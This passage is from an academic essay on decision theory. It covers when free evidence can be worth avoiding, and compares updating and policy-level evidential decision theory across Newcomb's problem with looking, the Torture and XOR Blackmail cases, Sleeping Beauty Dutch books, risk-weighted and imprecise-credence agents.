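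where the sum runs over the outcomes e₁ of experiment 1. The noise g must not depend on the state, or it would carry information of its own. Ye's illustration is a teacher who writes down the date of an exam and a short-sighted pupil who copies it out. The copy cannot be more informative about the date than the original. Similarly, a sample of one person is a garbling of a sample of two, because one can throw away one of the two results at random.

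One experiment is more informative than another if the second is a garbling of the first but not vice versa. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. One medical test may catch every case of a disease but raise many false alarms, while another raises none but misses many cases, and neither need be a garbling of the other. The ranking also depends on what the agent wants to know. A 90% accurate forecast is more informative about the weather than an 80% accurate one, but not about what the 80% accurate forecaster will say.

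Ye proves that a more informative experiment allows every pattern of behaviour that a less informative one allows, and in some decision problems allows more. A pattern of behaviour is the probability of each act in each state. Suppose that experiment 2 is a garbling of experiment 1, and that an agent has any policy for experiment 2. With experiment 1, the agent can see its outcome, use g to draw a simulated outcome of experiment 2, and follow the policy for that simulated outcome. In every state, each act then has the same probability as it would if the agent ran experiment 2 and followed the policy.

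The converse also holds. Suppose a decision problem has exactly one act for each outcome of experiment 2, and the policy is to do the act that matches the outcome. If an agent with experiment 1 can do each act with the same probability in every state, possibly by randomizing, then its acts reproduce the distribution of experiment 2's outcomes. So experiment 2 is a garbling of experiment 1.

Not looking counts here as an experiment with only one possible outcome. It is a garbling of every experiment, since an agent can imitate not looking by ignoring what it sees. In the umbrella case, as in the coin bet, the better-informed agent can therefore do everything that the worse-informed agent can, and sometimes more.

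### A fixed standard of value

Having more options helps only if the agent keeps ranking them the same way. Ye considers an agent that can choose plan a or b now, or first run a free experiment that adds plan c. Before the experiment, it prefers c to b and b to a. If the experiment reverses this ranking and the agent follows its new preferences, it chooses a. By its earlier ranking, it would have done better to skip the experiment and choose b. An evidential agent that looks into the opaque box is in a similar position.

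Ye therefore restricts the principle to resolute agents. If an agent is certain to follow whichever available plan was best beforehand, it should consider the more informative of two free experiments at least as good as the other. Ye leaves open whether rational agents must be resolute. A resolute agent need not trust itself to update correctly, since a device could carry out its plan for it.

Under the assumptions of Good's theorem, an agent that updates is automatically resolute. A policy's prior expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation, and each term depends only on the act the policy prescribes for that observation. The best policy therefore maximizes every term. Updating on an observation selects its term and rescales the probabilities in it, which does not change the ranking of acts. In Newcomb's problem with looking, the terms are not independent in this way, because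 what the agent would do on seeing a full box affects how likely it is to see one.

Ye criticizes Conditionality for two reasons. The principle does not apply to evidence such as a glance at the unmarked clock, because Ahmed and Salow's questions must have answers that exclude one another. Ye also thinks the principle is too weak even in ordinary cases. An agent that bets at once has trivially made its bet depend on whether a double-headed coin would land heads. If that counts, the agent satisfies Conditionality without waiting for any evidence.

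The criticism about trivial questions is mostly about wording, since the formal result compares M^Q with M for every question Q, including informative ones. An agent that bets at once has not chosen from the larger menu that an informative question would give it. The criticism about overlapping evidence is stronger. Ye's principle also covers noisy sources, such as the two forecasts, without first turning each forecast into a question with exact answers.

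### The invariance condition

Neither result applies to Newcomb's problem as it stands. Ye sets aside cases in which states of the world depend on acts. Ahmed and Salow restrict their result in a similar way by treating a policy of ignoring the evidence as the same option as the act it repeats. That is reasonable if only the payoff in each world matters, but an evidential agent also cares how probable each world is, given that it takes the option. For any given contents, taking one box pays the same whether or not the agent looks first, but the agent might regard looking as a sign that the box is empty.

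The extension to EDT therefore needs a further premise, the invariance condition: doing an act after looking and ignoring the result is worth as much as doing it without looking. Write L for looking, N for not looking, U for utility and π_a for the ignoring policy that assigns act a to every observation. The condition is then

E[U | L, π_a] = E[U | N, a] for every act a.

With this premise, the proof for policy-level EDT takes one line:

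max_π E[U | L, π] ≥ max_a E[U | L, π_a] = max_a E[U | N, a].

The inequality holds because the policies available after looking include those that ignore the observation. The equality is the invariance condition. Looking is strictly better when some policy that reacts to the observation is worth more than every policy that ignores it. The proof also works with the weaker premise that the act that is best without looking loses no value when the agent looks first.

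This proof does not require the states to be independent of what the agent does. In E[U | L, π], the million can have a probability of 0.99 under one policy and 0.01 under another. Good's proof needs a single set of weights for the states, but the policy-level proof needs only a single value for each policy. An agent that evaluates policies once, from its prior standpoint, meets this requirement.

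The premise is necessary because the conclusion is about looking, not just having the option to look. An agent can always decline an optional offer of information, so adding the offer to its menu cannot make the menu worse. That would be true even if the agent were willing to pay a large sum not to look. The invariance condition rules out such a payment.

The expected values must also be defined. An agent cannot condition on a policy to which it assigns zero probability, just as it cannot condition on an act with zero probability, so it must start out at least somewhat uncertain about which policy it will follow.

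Some definitions of the value of information have the invariance condition built in. In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) say a variable has value of information if the best policy that may use it has strictly higher expected utility than the best policy that may not. In their models, a policy that ignores the variable has the same expected utility whether or not the variable is available, so the best policy with the variable never does worse than the best policy without it.

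The proof does not show that the agent values policies sensibly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes people fond of cats. It can pay a doctor 4 units to remove any risk, or stay away and perhaps meet a kitten. Petting the kitten is worth 1 and being sick is worth −10. Infected agents usually pet a kitten if they meet one, and healthy agents usually don't. An agent that counts only its next act as evidence values staying away and not petting at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. An agent that counts its whole policy as evidence values the same plan at about −3.5, because planning not to pet a kitten is already a sign of health, and so it stays away. Policy-level EDT also recommends staying away. Evaluating whole policies gives the agent a stable standard, but it can still favor a plan for being a sign of health, even when the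 plan does nothing to make it healthy.

### Newcomb's problem with looking, policy by policy

An agent that looks into the opaque box has four policies. It can take one box whatever it sees, take both whatever it sees, take one if the box is full and both if it is empty, or do the opposite. The usual description of the predictor does not determine the value of the last two, because the agent's choice depends on the contents and the contents depend on a forecast of that choice. To evaluate these policies, one has to specify exactly what the predictor forecasts.

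Suppose that she forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and puts in the million if she expects it to take only that box. For agents who do not look, she forecasts their choice as usual, and in either case she is right 99% of the time. Taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty is then worth

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010.

Taking one box without looking is worth $990,000. Looking adds $10, because in the 1% of cases in which the predictor has wrongly left the box empty, the agent can take the $1,000. Looking would add $100 if the predictor were right only 90% of the time, and nothing if the predictor were perfect.

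Other rules give different results. The predictor might forecast what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, and fill the box if she expects it to take only that one. She might fill it only if she expects the agent to take one box whatever it sees. Or she might forecast the act that the agent actually ends up performing, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues. At 99% accuracy, the policies have these values:

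| Policy after looking | Forecasts the choice on seeing a full box | Forecasts the choice on seeing an empty box | Fills only for one-boxing in both cases | Forecasts the actual act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box in both cases | 990,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | 990,010 | 10,990 | 10,990 | 500,500 |
| Both if full, one if empty | 10,010 | 990,990 | 10,010 | 500,500 |
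| Both boxes in both cases | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The ignoring policies in the top and bottom rows are worth the same under every rule, and the same as the corresponding acts without looking. An agent that does the same thing whatever it sees gives the predictor only one choice to forecast, so its result doesn't depend on the rule. The invariance condition therefore holds in all four columns, and the best policy is never worth less than 990,000. The best policy does depend on the rule. When the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the agent does best to plan to leave the $1,000 if the box is empty and take both if it is full, because the box will then probably be full.

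The table also shows how an updating agent goes wrong, as judged from the prior standpoint. In one case, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If the agent changes its plan for a full box from taking one box to taking both, it gains $1,000 whenever it sees the million, but its chance of seeing the million falls from 99% to 1%. An agent that has already seen the million and updated on it counts only the extra $1,000, which it would have to give up to follow the best policy.

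When a predictor forecasts the actual act and the agent reacts to what is in the box, the predictor's accuracy may not determine the contents. Suppose the agent will take only that box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. If the predictor forecasts one box, she fills it, and the agent takes one box. If she forecasts both, she leaves it empty, and the agent takes both. Either forecast would come true. Everitt and colleagues arrive at 500,500 because their model starts with full and empty boxes equally likely, and nothing about this policy favours one over the other.

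For an agent that does the opposite, no forecast can come true, so no predictor can be 99% accurate about it. If the predictor forecasts one box, she fills the box, and the agent takes both. If she forecasts both, she leaves it empty, and the agent takes one. The model still gives this policy a value of 500,500, but only by counting every case of someone following it as one of the predictor's rare mistakes. One could complete the rule by having her leave the box empty whenever no forecast would come true. This agent would then take one empty box and get nothing. A rule based on what the agent would do on seeing a particular thing avoids the problem, because the contents of the box cannot make that forecast false.

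Optional Newcomb, the version in which the agent can pay $1 to keep the contents hidden, also meets the invariance condition. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, what the predictor puts in the box depends only on how many boxes she expects the agent to take, not on whether she expects it to pay. Paying and taking one box is therefore worth exactly $1 less than refusing to pay and taking one box whatever the experimenters reveal, so an agent that follows policy-level EDT does not pay.

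### When looking itself makes a difference

The result changes if the predictor's choice depends on whether the agent looks. Suppose she fills the box only if she expects the agent both to refuse to look and to take one box, and she is right 99% of the time. Not looking and taking one box is still worth $990,000. Looking and then taking one box is worth $10,000. The best policy that includes looking is to take both boxes whatever is inside, which is worth $11,000. An agent using policy-level EDT would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking, just as an updating evidential agent would in the original case.

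The information here is free, since the box is already full or empty and looking does not change what any act would yield. So choosing policies in advance does not remove every motive to avoid free information. Anyone who accepts one-boxing will find it hard to blame the agent for avoiding it, because the predictor has in effect offered a million dollars for not looking.

The condition also fails when a rival reacts to the looking. If a card player peeks at the next card and a rival notices and plays differently, the player may do worse even if they ignore what they saw. This is less of a challenge to the argument, because the peek has changed what the player's acts will yield and so was not free.

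Looking can also be a symptom of a bad situation when no predictor or rival is involved. For example, people who ask for a medical test are more likely to be ill. Ignoring what one has seen can be a symptom too. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best available act only if cosmic rays had disturbed its workings. Conditional on taking that act, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. Similarly, if an agent thought it would look and then ignore the result only if something had gone wrong with it, it would count that policy as bad news, and the invariance condition would fail.

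## Paying for better news: the torture and blackmail cases

An evidential agent that pays to keep Newcomb's box closed at least stops its later self from taking both boxes. Critics of evidential decision theory (EDT) have also described agents that pay for favourable evidence when no later choice depends on it, so the payment gets them only better news.

### The ostrich

Stalnaker (1980) used the image of the ostrich before Lewis did, in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972. He noted that an act can be evidence for a desirable state without helping to bring it about, and wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat this as a reason for the act. Such a person would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same. In 1981 Lewis charged EDT with "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters outside the agent's control. The charge is narrower than it may sound.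 EDT does not recommend a pill that makes people believe everything is fine, because taking the pill is not evidence that anything is fine.

Both men had Newcomb's problem in mind. Isaacs and Levinstein reject it as a test of the charge because agents who follow other theories also take one box. One of these theories is functional decision theory, under which an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output. The agent takes one box because the predictor's forecast depends on that procedure. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replied to the argument that one-boxers end up richer by saying that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational, but he admitted that a one-boxer could consistently reject this reply. He tried to imagine a predictor who rewards whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard, but this is contradictory because a convincing offer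 of a million dollars for an act makes that act rational by the same standard. He called the result a standoff.

A stronger case against EDT would be one in which its followers pay for good news and end up no better off.

### The Torture case

Isaacs and Levinstein offer such a case. John's captors flip a fair coin in private. They will eventually free him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First, they show him a coloured light in each of two rounds. The light matches the coin with 90% probability, with green for heads and red for tails. John has a choice only when he sees red. He may then pay $1 to rig the light so that it will be red in any later round. After the first round, his captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he always decides the same way when he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

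Paying cannot help John, since it only spoils a later signal in the first round and does nothing in the second. But it does improve the news. If John is someone who refuses to pay, every red light he sees is a genuine signal, and his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, this could be the second round, and the light could be red only because he rigged it. In that case, the chance of torture is 0.5 if he saw green in the first round, because the two signals cancel out, and still 0.9 if he saw red both times. His overall credence is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9, and an evidential agent that fears torture enough will pay to lower it.

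So John's dollar buys him evidence that he also paid in the past. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns its customers of migraines a day ahead and, for an extra fee, also sends them false warnings at random. Each warning would then be less alarming, but nobody would have fewer migraines. EDT does not recommend buying the false warnings, since the risk of a migraine is the same either way. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had paid for the false ones.

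### Which round is it?

John's exact credence depends on how he should reason about which round he is in. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as what time it is, self-locating beliefs. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which Michael Titelbaum named, evidence about one's own place should never change one's credences about what the world is like. On this view, John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he pays, the probability of that is 0.59 and his credence in torture is 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84. An evidential agent that accepted the thesis would therefore not pay the dollar.

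Most philosophers reject the thesis, and Isaacs and Levinstein mention one odd consequence of it. If the captors replace each green flash with the sequence green, green, red and each red flash with green, red, red, John is sure to see both colours at some point. The thesis then implies that the flashes give him no information about the coin.

To avoid the dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second fair coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John now never has the same experience twice, so the thesis no longer makes a difference. Theories of self-locating belief disagree mainly about worlds that contain different numbers of experiences, and John has two experiences however the first coin lands, so all the major theories give the same answer. They calculate that after a dim red light, the credence in torture is about 0.867 for someone who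 pays and 0.9 for someone who does not.

Of 200 prisoners in John's position, 100 face torture and 100 will go free. If they all pay, 90 of those facing torture see red in the first round. Those 90 see red again in the second round, along with 9 of the other 10. Among those who will go free, 10 see red in the first round and 19 in the second.

| | Nobody pays | Everybody pays |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights seen by prisoners facing torture | 180 | 189 |
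| Red lights seen by prisoners who will go free | 20 | 29 |
| Share of red lights seen by those facing torture | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| Prisoners tortured | 100 | 100 |
| Total paid | $0 | $218 |

Half of the red lights are dim, and the shares are the same for dim lights as for bright ones. Paying adds 9 red lights to each group, which lowers the share that belongs to the prisoners facing torture but not the number of those prisoners.

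An updating evidential agent considers only that share. Someone who pays and sees a dim red light has a 92% chance of also seeing a bright red one, so the expected cost over both rounds is $1.92. Paying lowers the credence in torture by 0.033. John will therefore pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $58 to him.

### The same case from the prior standpoint

Before the first light, John can compare whole policies. Let T be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as being tortured. The coin is fair and his captors toss it in private, so it is as likely to land tails whichever policy he follows. The 200 prisoners pay $218 between them, or $1.09 each, so the policies have these values:

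E[U | pay after any red light] = −0.5T − 1.09

E[U | never pay] = −0.5T.

Refusing is better however large T is. Paying only after a dim red light would cost 50 cents on average and would not reduce the risk of torture either. John should therefore not pay, according to policy-level EDT. This follows from the definition of policy-level EDT and requires no theory of self-locating belief, because the calculation does not depend on which round it is. The result is the same without the second coin.

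Isaacs and Levinstein apply only two alternatives, causal and functional decision theory, and both theories recommend refusing to pay. They mention Meacham's cohesive decision theory but do not work out what it recommends in Torture.

An updating evidentialist has few ways to avoid paying. Jeffrey and Eells explored a defence in which an agent notices beforehand what it is about to choose, but this does not help here, because whether the second light is informative depends on whether John actually paid. Blaming the memory loss does not help either, since the same problem arises if John has a twin and each is sure that both will choose alike. One could require an agent to choose only acts that it would still prefer after learning that it had chosen them. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this would plausibly change the verdict but object that such requirements sometimes rule out every available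 act.

This time, evidentialists also cannot argue that they end up richer. People who pay face torture just as often as people who do not, and they lose the money they paid.

### Evidential blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein had earlier described a case, which they call Evidential Blackmail, in which an agent pays for news that comes by letter. An AI agent trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest, and who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a letter demanding $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. The letter explains all this. Others call the case XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", because the letter arrives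 only if there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both.

The structure is easier to see with smaller numbers. Suppose that a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000, and that the letter demands $1,000. The outcomes are then as follows:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| The owner would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
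| The owner would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Once the letter has arrived, an updating evidential agent compares the two cells that contain a letter. If it pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000. If it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. So it pays, although the payment has no effect on whether the house has termites.

From the prior standpoint the agent has to count all four cells:

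Expected loss if it would pay = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990

Expected loss if it would refuse = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

A policy of paying therefore costs $990 on average. Policy-level EDT recommends refusing, which adds no cost to the termite risk the owner already faced. In the original version, paying costs $99.6 million on average. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an online essay on whether decision theory needs causal reasoning, also concludes that an evidential agent that chose its policy at the outset would solve XOR Blackmail.

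An updating agent that foresees its own behaviour would pay up to $990 for a filter that deleted the letter unread, even though receiving the letter would be excellent news for this agent, since it would prove that the house was sound. This fee resembles the one in Optional Newcomb, because it prevents a later choice that the agent already regards as a mistake. The $1,000 payment cannot be justified in this way. An agent with the best policy does not need the filter, because it ignores the letter. Ignoring the letter is worth exactly as much as never getting one, so the invariance condition holds for the act this agent chooses.

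An owner's willingness to pay determines only which owners get a letter. Out of 10,000 owners who would pay, 9,900 get a letter and lose $1,000 each. Out of 10,000 who would refuse, only 100 get a letter, and each loses $1,000,000. Someone who looked only at owners with letters might therefore think that paying is wise, but both groups have 100 infested houses.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right 99% of the time, an owner who gets the letter and refuses to pay has a 50% chance of termites, while one who pays has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. An updating evidential agent still pays, and its policy costs about $980 on average. Isaacs and Levinstein nevertheless regard Torture as the stronger case. It requires only that John can predict himself, and the agent interferes directly with the signal to get better news.

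### Conitzer's bets against Sleeping Beauty

Evidential agents can also accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that they accept individually on their merits but that together guarantee a loss. The best-known examples with memory loss involve the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her only on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. On Tuesday she does not remember Monday. Halfers say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, and thirders say it should be 1/3.

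Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday Beauty buys a bet for 15 that pays 30 on tails, and each time she wakes she buys a bet for 10 that pays 20 on heads. She loses 5 however the coin lands. But a halfer who follows EDT declines the second bet. She reasons that if she accepts it now, she accepts it on every waking, so she would lose 20 on tails and gain only 10 on heads. Rachael Briggs proved that halfers who follow EDT are safe from all such books, and so are thirders who follow causal decision theory (CDT). Defenders of halfing still use this kind of reply, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) answers Hitchcock by rejecting CDT for the problem.

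Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) drops this assumption. The researchers wake Beauty on both days, in rooms of different colours. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday a bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if that coin landed "opposite".

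| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 |
| Waking bet | −24 (one offer) | +18 (two offers) |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Beauty accepts the Sunday bet, which is worth 1 on average. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three possibilities remain, all equally likely, and in two of them the second coin landed "opposite". Since nothing distinguishes white from black as far as the bets are concerned, she takes accepting now as evidence that she also accepts in the black room. By her reckoning the bet is worth

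(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4,

and she accepts it. In a black room she would reason the same way. A causal agent counts only the present bet, which it values at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2, and declines.

Conitzer traces the error to a biased selection of cases. When Beauty asks how accepting would turn out in black rooms, she has already ruled out the only world in which accepting in a black room loses money, where she sees a black room and a grey room but no white one. The blackmail victim similarly considers only the two cells with letters.

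Beauty could escape if she treated her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left will also expect her to be kind to people on her right. Even if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms, she still accepts. The bookmaker needs no special knowledge, since he could sleep through the experiment alongside her and lose his memory in the same way.

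Choosing a policy on Sunday avoids the loss. On Sunday, the policy of always accepting the waking bet is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. Accepting it only in white rooms, or only in black rooms, is worth −1.5, and never accepting it is worth 0. Policy-level EDT therefore takes the Sunday bet, declines the waking bets and expects to gain 1. More generally, if an agent can refuse every bet and lose nothing, a policy that guarantees a loss is never the best one.

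This case does not depend on memory loss. Conitzer describes two Beauties who share a bank account. One wakes whenever the original Beauty would have seen white, and the other whenever she would have seen black. If they are psychological twins who follow EDT and cannot communicate, they lose in the same way. Conitzer is less confident that a guaranteed loss shared between two agents shows irrationality, though these two want exactly the same thing. If each carries out the policy that was best for both on Sunday, they also decline the waking bets.

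CDT avoids this Dutch book without choosing policies in advance, but it does worse in other cases. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that a causal thirder gets the highest possible expected payout, as judged from the start, when the payoffs from separate wakings add up and no choice affects later wakings or what she knows on them. This can fail when the payoffs interact. In one game Beauty wakes three times, cannot tell the wakings apart, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 for never pressing Right, $300 for pressing it once, nothing for pressing it twice and $100 for pressing it three times. If she is sure that she chose, or will choose, the same button on both other days, then by causal reasoning pressing Right today gains her $100, whichever button that is. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, when pressing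 Left every time would have earned her $200. An evidential agent presses Left, and so does an agent that compares the two uniform policies in advance.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether suitable beliefs about where it is could lead a CDT agent to the policy that is best in advance. For example, the agent might believe that it may be a simulation inside the predictor. They judge policies by a standard much like policy-level EDT. Such beliefs exist under certain conditions, but in some problems where other agents' behaviour changes abruptly with the agent's policy, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always make CDT compatible with the best policy.

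## Whether updating or evidentialism is the cause

Choosing a policy in advance stops an evidential agent from paying in Newcomb's problem with looking, the Torture case and the blackmail case. Either updating or evidentialism could be responsible for the payments, because the agents that pay in these cases are both updaters and evidentialists. To separate the two, one can consider agents that update but aren't evidentialists, and then evidentialists that choose a policy once and never update.

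### A cautious agent

Ye's cautious agent, which refuses a free test, follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory, and its acts are no evidence about the state of the world. These are its two lotteries:

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Buchak's formula starts with a lottery's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement on it. An expected-utility agent would multiply each improvement by the probability p of doing at least that well. A risk-averse agent multiplies it by a smaller number r(p), here p squared, so a 1/2 chance of an improvement counts for only 1/4. The lotteries then have these values:

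L1: 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)² = 10/36, or about 0.28

L2: −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 5/36, or about 0.14.

The agent prefers L1. If the test rules out state 3, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 rise to 1/3 and 2/3, and the values become

L1: 1 + 1 × (1/3)² = 10/9, or about 1.11

L2: −1 + 5 × (2/3)² = 11/9, or about 1.22.

The test has doubled the chance of winning 4, but because the agent squares probabilities, its weight has quadrupled, from 1/9 to 4/9. So the agent switches to L2. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and would pay up to 0.14, the difference between the lotteries' present values, to avoid the test.

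If the agent instead carries out the policy that was best beforehand, it takes L1 whatever the test result. That policy is worth 0.28, the same as L1 without the test, so the agent has no reason to pay.

Ye credits the decision theorist Peter Wakker with the general explanation. L1 and L2 pay the same in state 3, so in standard theory that state should not affect which is better. Risk-weighted theory drops this requirement, known as the independence axiom. An agent that prefers L1 while state 3 is possible and L2 once it is ruled out will not want to learn whether state 3 holds.

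### The unmarked clock

The agent in front of Ye's four-position clock is more conventional, since it maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes on its evidence. Its bets gain 40 cents if right and lose 60 if wrong, and after a look it is wrong wherever the hand is:

| Position of the hand | Positions the agent cannot rule out | Its bet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 2 | Even | −60 cents |
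| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Odd | −60 cents |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Even | −60 cents |
| 4 | 3, 4, 1 | Odd | −60 cents |

After each look, the agent is two-thirds confident of winning and expects to gain about 7 cents, but beforehand it would pay up to 60 cents not to look. The policy of declining both bets whatever it sees is worth 0, and an agent sure to follow that policy can look without harm.

One may doubt that an agent could act on evidence it cannot identify. Ahmed and Salow, who use a clock with 60 positions, reply that an agent can act rationally on a belief without knowing that it has the belief. Chrysippus's dog, for example, reaches a place where three paths meet, smells no quarry on two of them and runs down the third, without knowing that it believes anything. They also describe a variant in which the agent does know what it will want. When the hand is at an odd position, the agent gets a slightly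 longer look, which lets it read the position exactly, but it cannot tell that the look was longer. Looking then always gives it evidence for odd, so it always bets on odd and loses 10 cents on average.

Another objection is that the sure loss depends on the agent treating all the positions it cannot rule out as about equally likely. At these stakes, the agent bets the wrong way only if a look leaves it less than 40% confident in the true position. Someone who glances at a clock might be 80% confident in the true position and 10% confident in each neighbouring one, and would then bet correctly.

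Ye also considers an agent that may misread its own evidence. When the hand is at 1, for example, the agent has an 80% chance of reacting as if it had the correct set of positions, a 10% chance of reacting as if it had the set for position 2, and a 10% chance of reacting as if it had the set for position 4. If it conditionalizes on the set it thinks it has, it loses 40 cents on average. If it planned to make the opposite bets, it would gain 20 cents on average, so the best policy does better than not looking.

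The agent can also get those 20 cents while updating. Under a rule of Dmitri Gallow's, which Ye discusses, the agent conditionalizes on reacting to a certain set of positions, not just on the hand being in that set. If it reacts as if the hand were at 4, 1 or 2, it becomes 80% confident that the hand is at 1 and bets on odd. So in this case the trouble comes from one way of updating, and a better way removes it.

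### Beliefs without exact probabilities

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) describes an agent with imprecise beliefs, which a set of probability functions represents better than any single one. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1.

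Before the agent knows which urn the coin selected, every probability function in its set gives black a probability of 0.5, and the bet is worth 1. Once it learns which urn, whichever it is, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet could be anything from −1 to 3. If the agent always picks the option with the best worst-case expected value, it will decline the bet after learning the urn, so it would pay up to 1 not to learn it. Planning to bet on black whichever urn it is would be worth 1, the same as betting without knowing the urn.

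Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule over sticking to plans. The rule lets an agent choose any option unless another is better according to every function in the agent's set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows the agent to do so.

### Causal agents that refuse to look

Even causal decision theory (CDT) can recommend against looking. Skyrms proved that Good's theorem holds for CDT when the information is free and affects only the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. But in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, Maher (1990) found an exception for cases where the decision to look is a symptomatic act.

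*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) simplifies Maher's example. Professor Finkelstein has put one quarter in a black box and another in a white box. A subject may bet that the black box's coin is heads up, winning 50 cents if it is and losing $1 if it isn't, and may look in the white box first. Finkelstein put the black box's coin heads up if he predicted that the subject would look, and his predictions are right 60% of the time. The subject starts out 50% confident that the black box's coin is heads up, and deciding to look raises this to 60%.

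Whether a causal agent looks depends on how much it would learn from the white box. Suppose that heads and tails are equally likely there, and that seeing them would leave the agent 70% and 50% confident in heads in the black box. It will then bet if it sees heads, expecting to gain 5 cents. But some of that 70% comes from the news that it chose to look, and CDT ignores such news when the agent is deciding whether to look. On these figures, the white box shows heads 58.3% of the time if the black box's coin is heads up and 37.5% of the time if it is not. The causal value of looking is therefore

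0.5 × 0.583 × 50 − 0.5 × 0.375 × 100 = −4 cents, roughly,

and the agent refuses to look. (In Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's own version the two figures are 80% and 40%, and the agent looks.) A plan to look and never bet would be worth 0. Maher proves more generally that a causal agent never refuses a free observation if it can control its future choices.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes a different repair. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has chosen it, its causal expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative. Under certain assumptions, looking is always ratifiable, so a theory that forbids only unratifiable acts never forbids it. The repair works because the agent treats its decision to look as evidence both when it evaluates looking and when it bets. One assumption is that not looking is no evidence about the coin. This cannot hold in the Finkelstein case, because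 the subject's initial 50% credence has to be an average of its credence given looking and its credence given not looking, but the proof that looking is ratifiable does not need this assumption. A more serious limit is the assumption that the final choice is no evidence about the state, which excludes Newcomb's problem with looking. Also, in some problems no act is ratifiable, so the theory permits nothing.

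### What the cases have in common

Updating is not enough to produce avoidance, however. The agent in Good's theorem updates and never loses by looking. Skyrms shows that the theorem requires very little of the way an agent learns. The agent doesn't even have to be able to put what it learned into words, as long as it trusts its later credences in the following sense:

Cr(h | my later credence in h will be x) = x.

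The agent at the unmarked clock violates this condition. If its later credence in "even" will be two-thirds, the hand is certainly at an odd position, so the left side is 0 and the right side is two-thirds. The cautious agent satisfies the condition, but it weighs the same prizes differently once state 3 is ruled out. An evidential agent in Newcomb's problem may trust its later credences about the box completely, but there is a change in how much it can infer about the contents from its choice.

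In every case where an agent avoids evidence, it expects to choose later by a standard that ranks its options differently from the one it uses now. The table gives the values each agent calculates before looking.

| Agent and problem | Does not look | Looks, then chooses afresh | Looks, then follows the best prior plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical agent, Red Rum | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cautious agent, two lotteries | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
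| Classical agent, unmarked clock (cents) | 0 | −60 | At least 0 |
| Agent with imprecise beliefs, urns | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal agent, Finkelstein's boxes (cents) | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Evidential agent, Newcomb with looking ($) | 990,000 | 11,000 | At least 990,000 |

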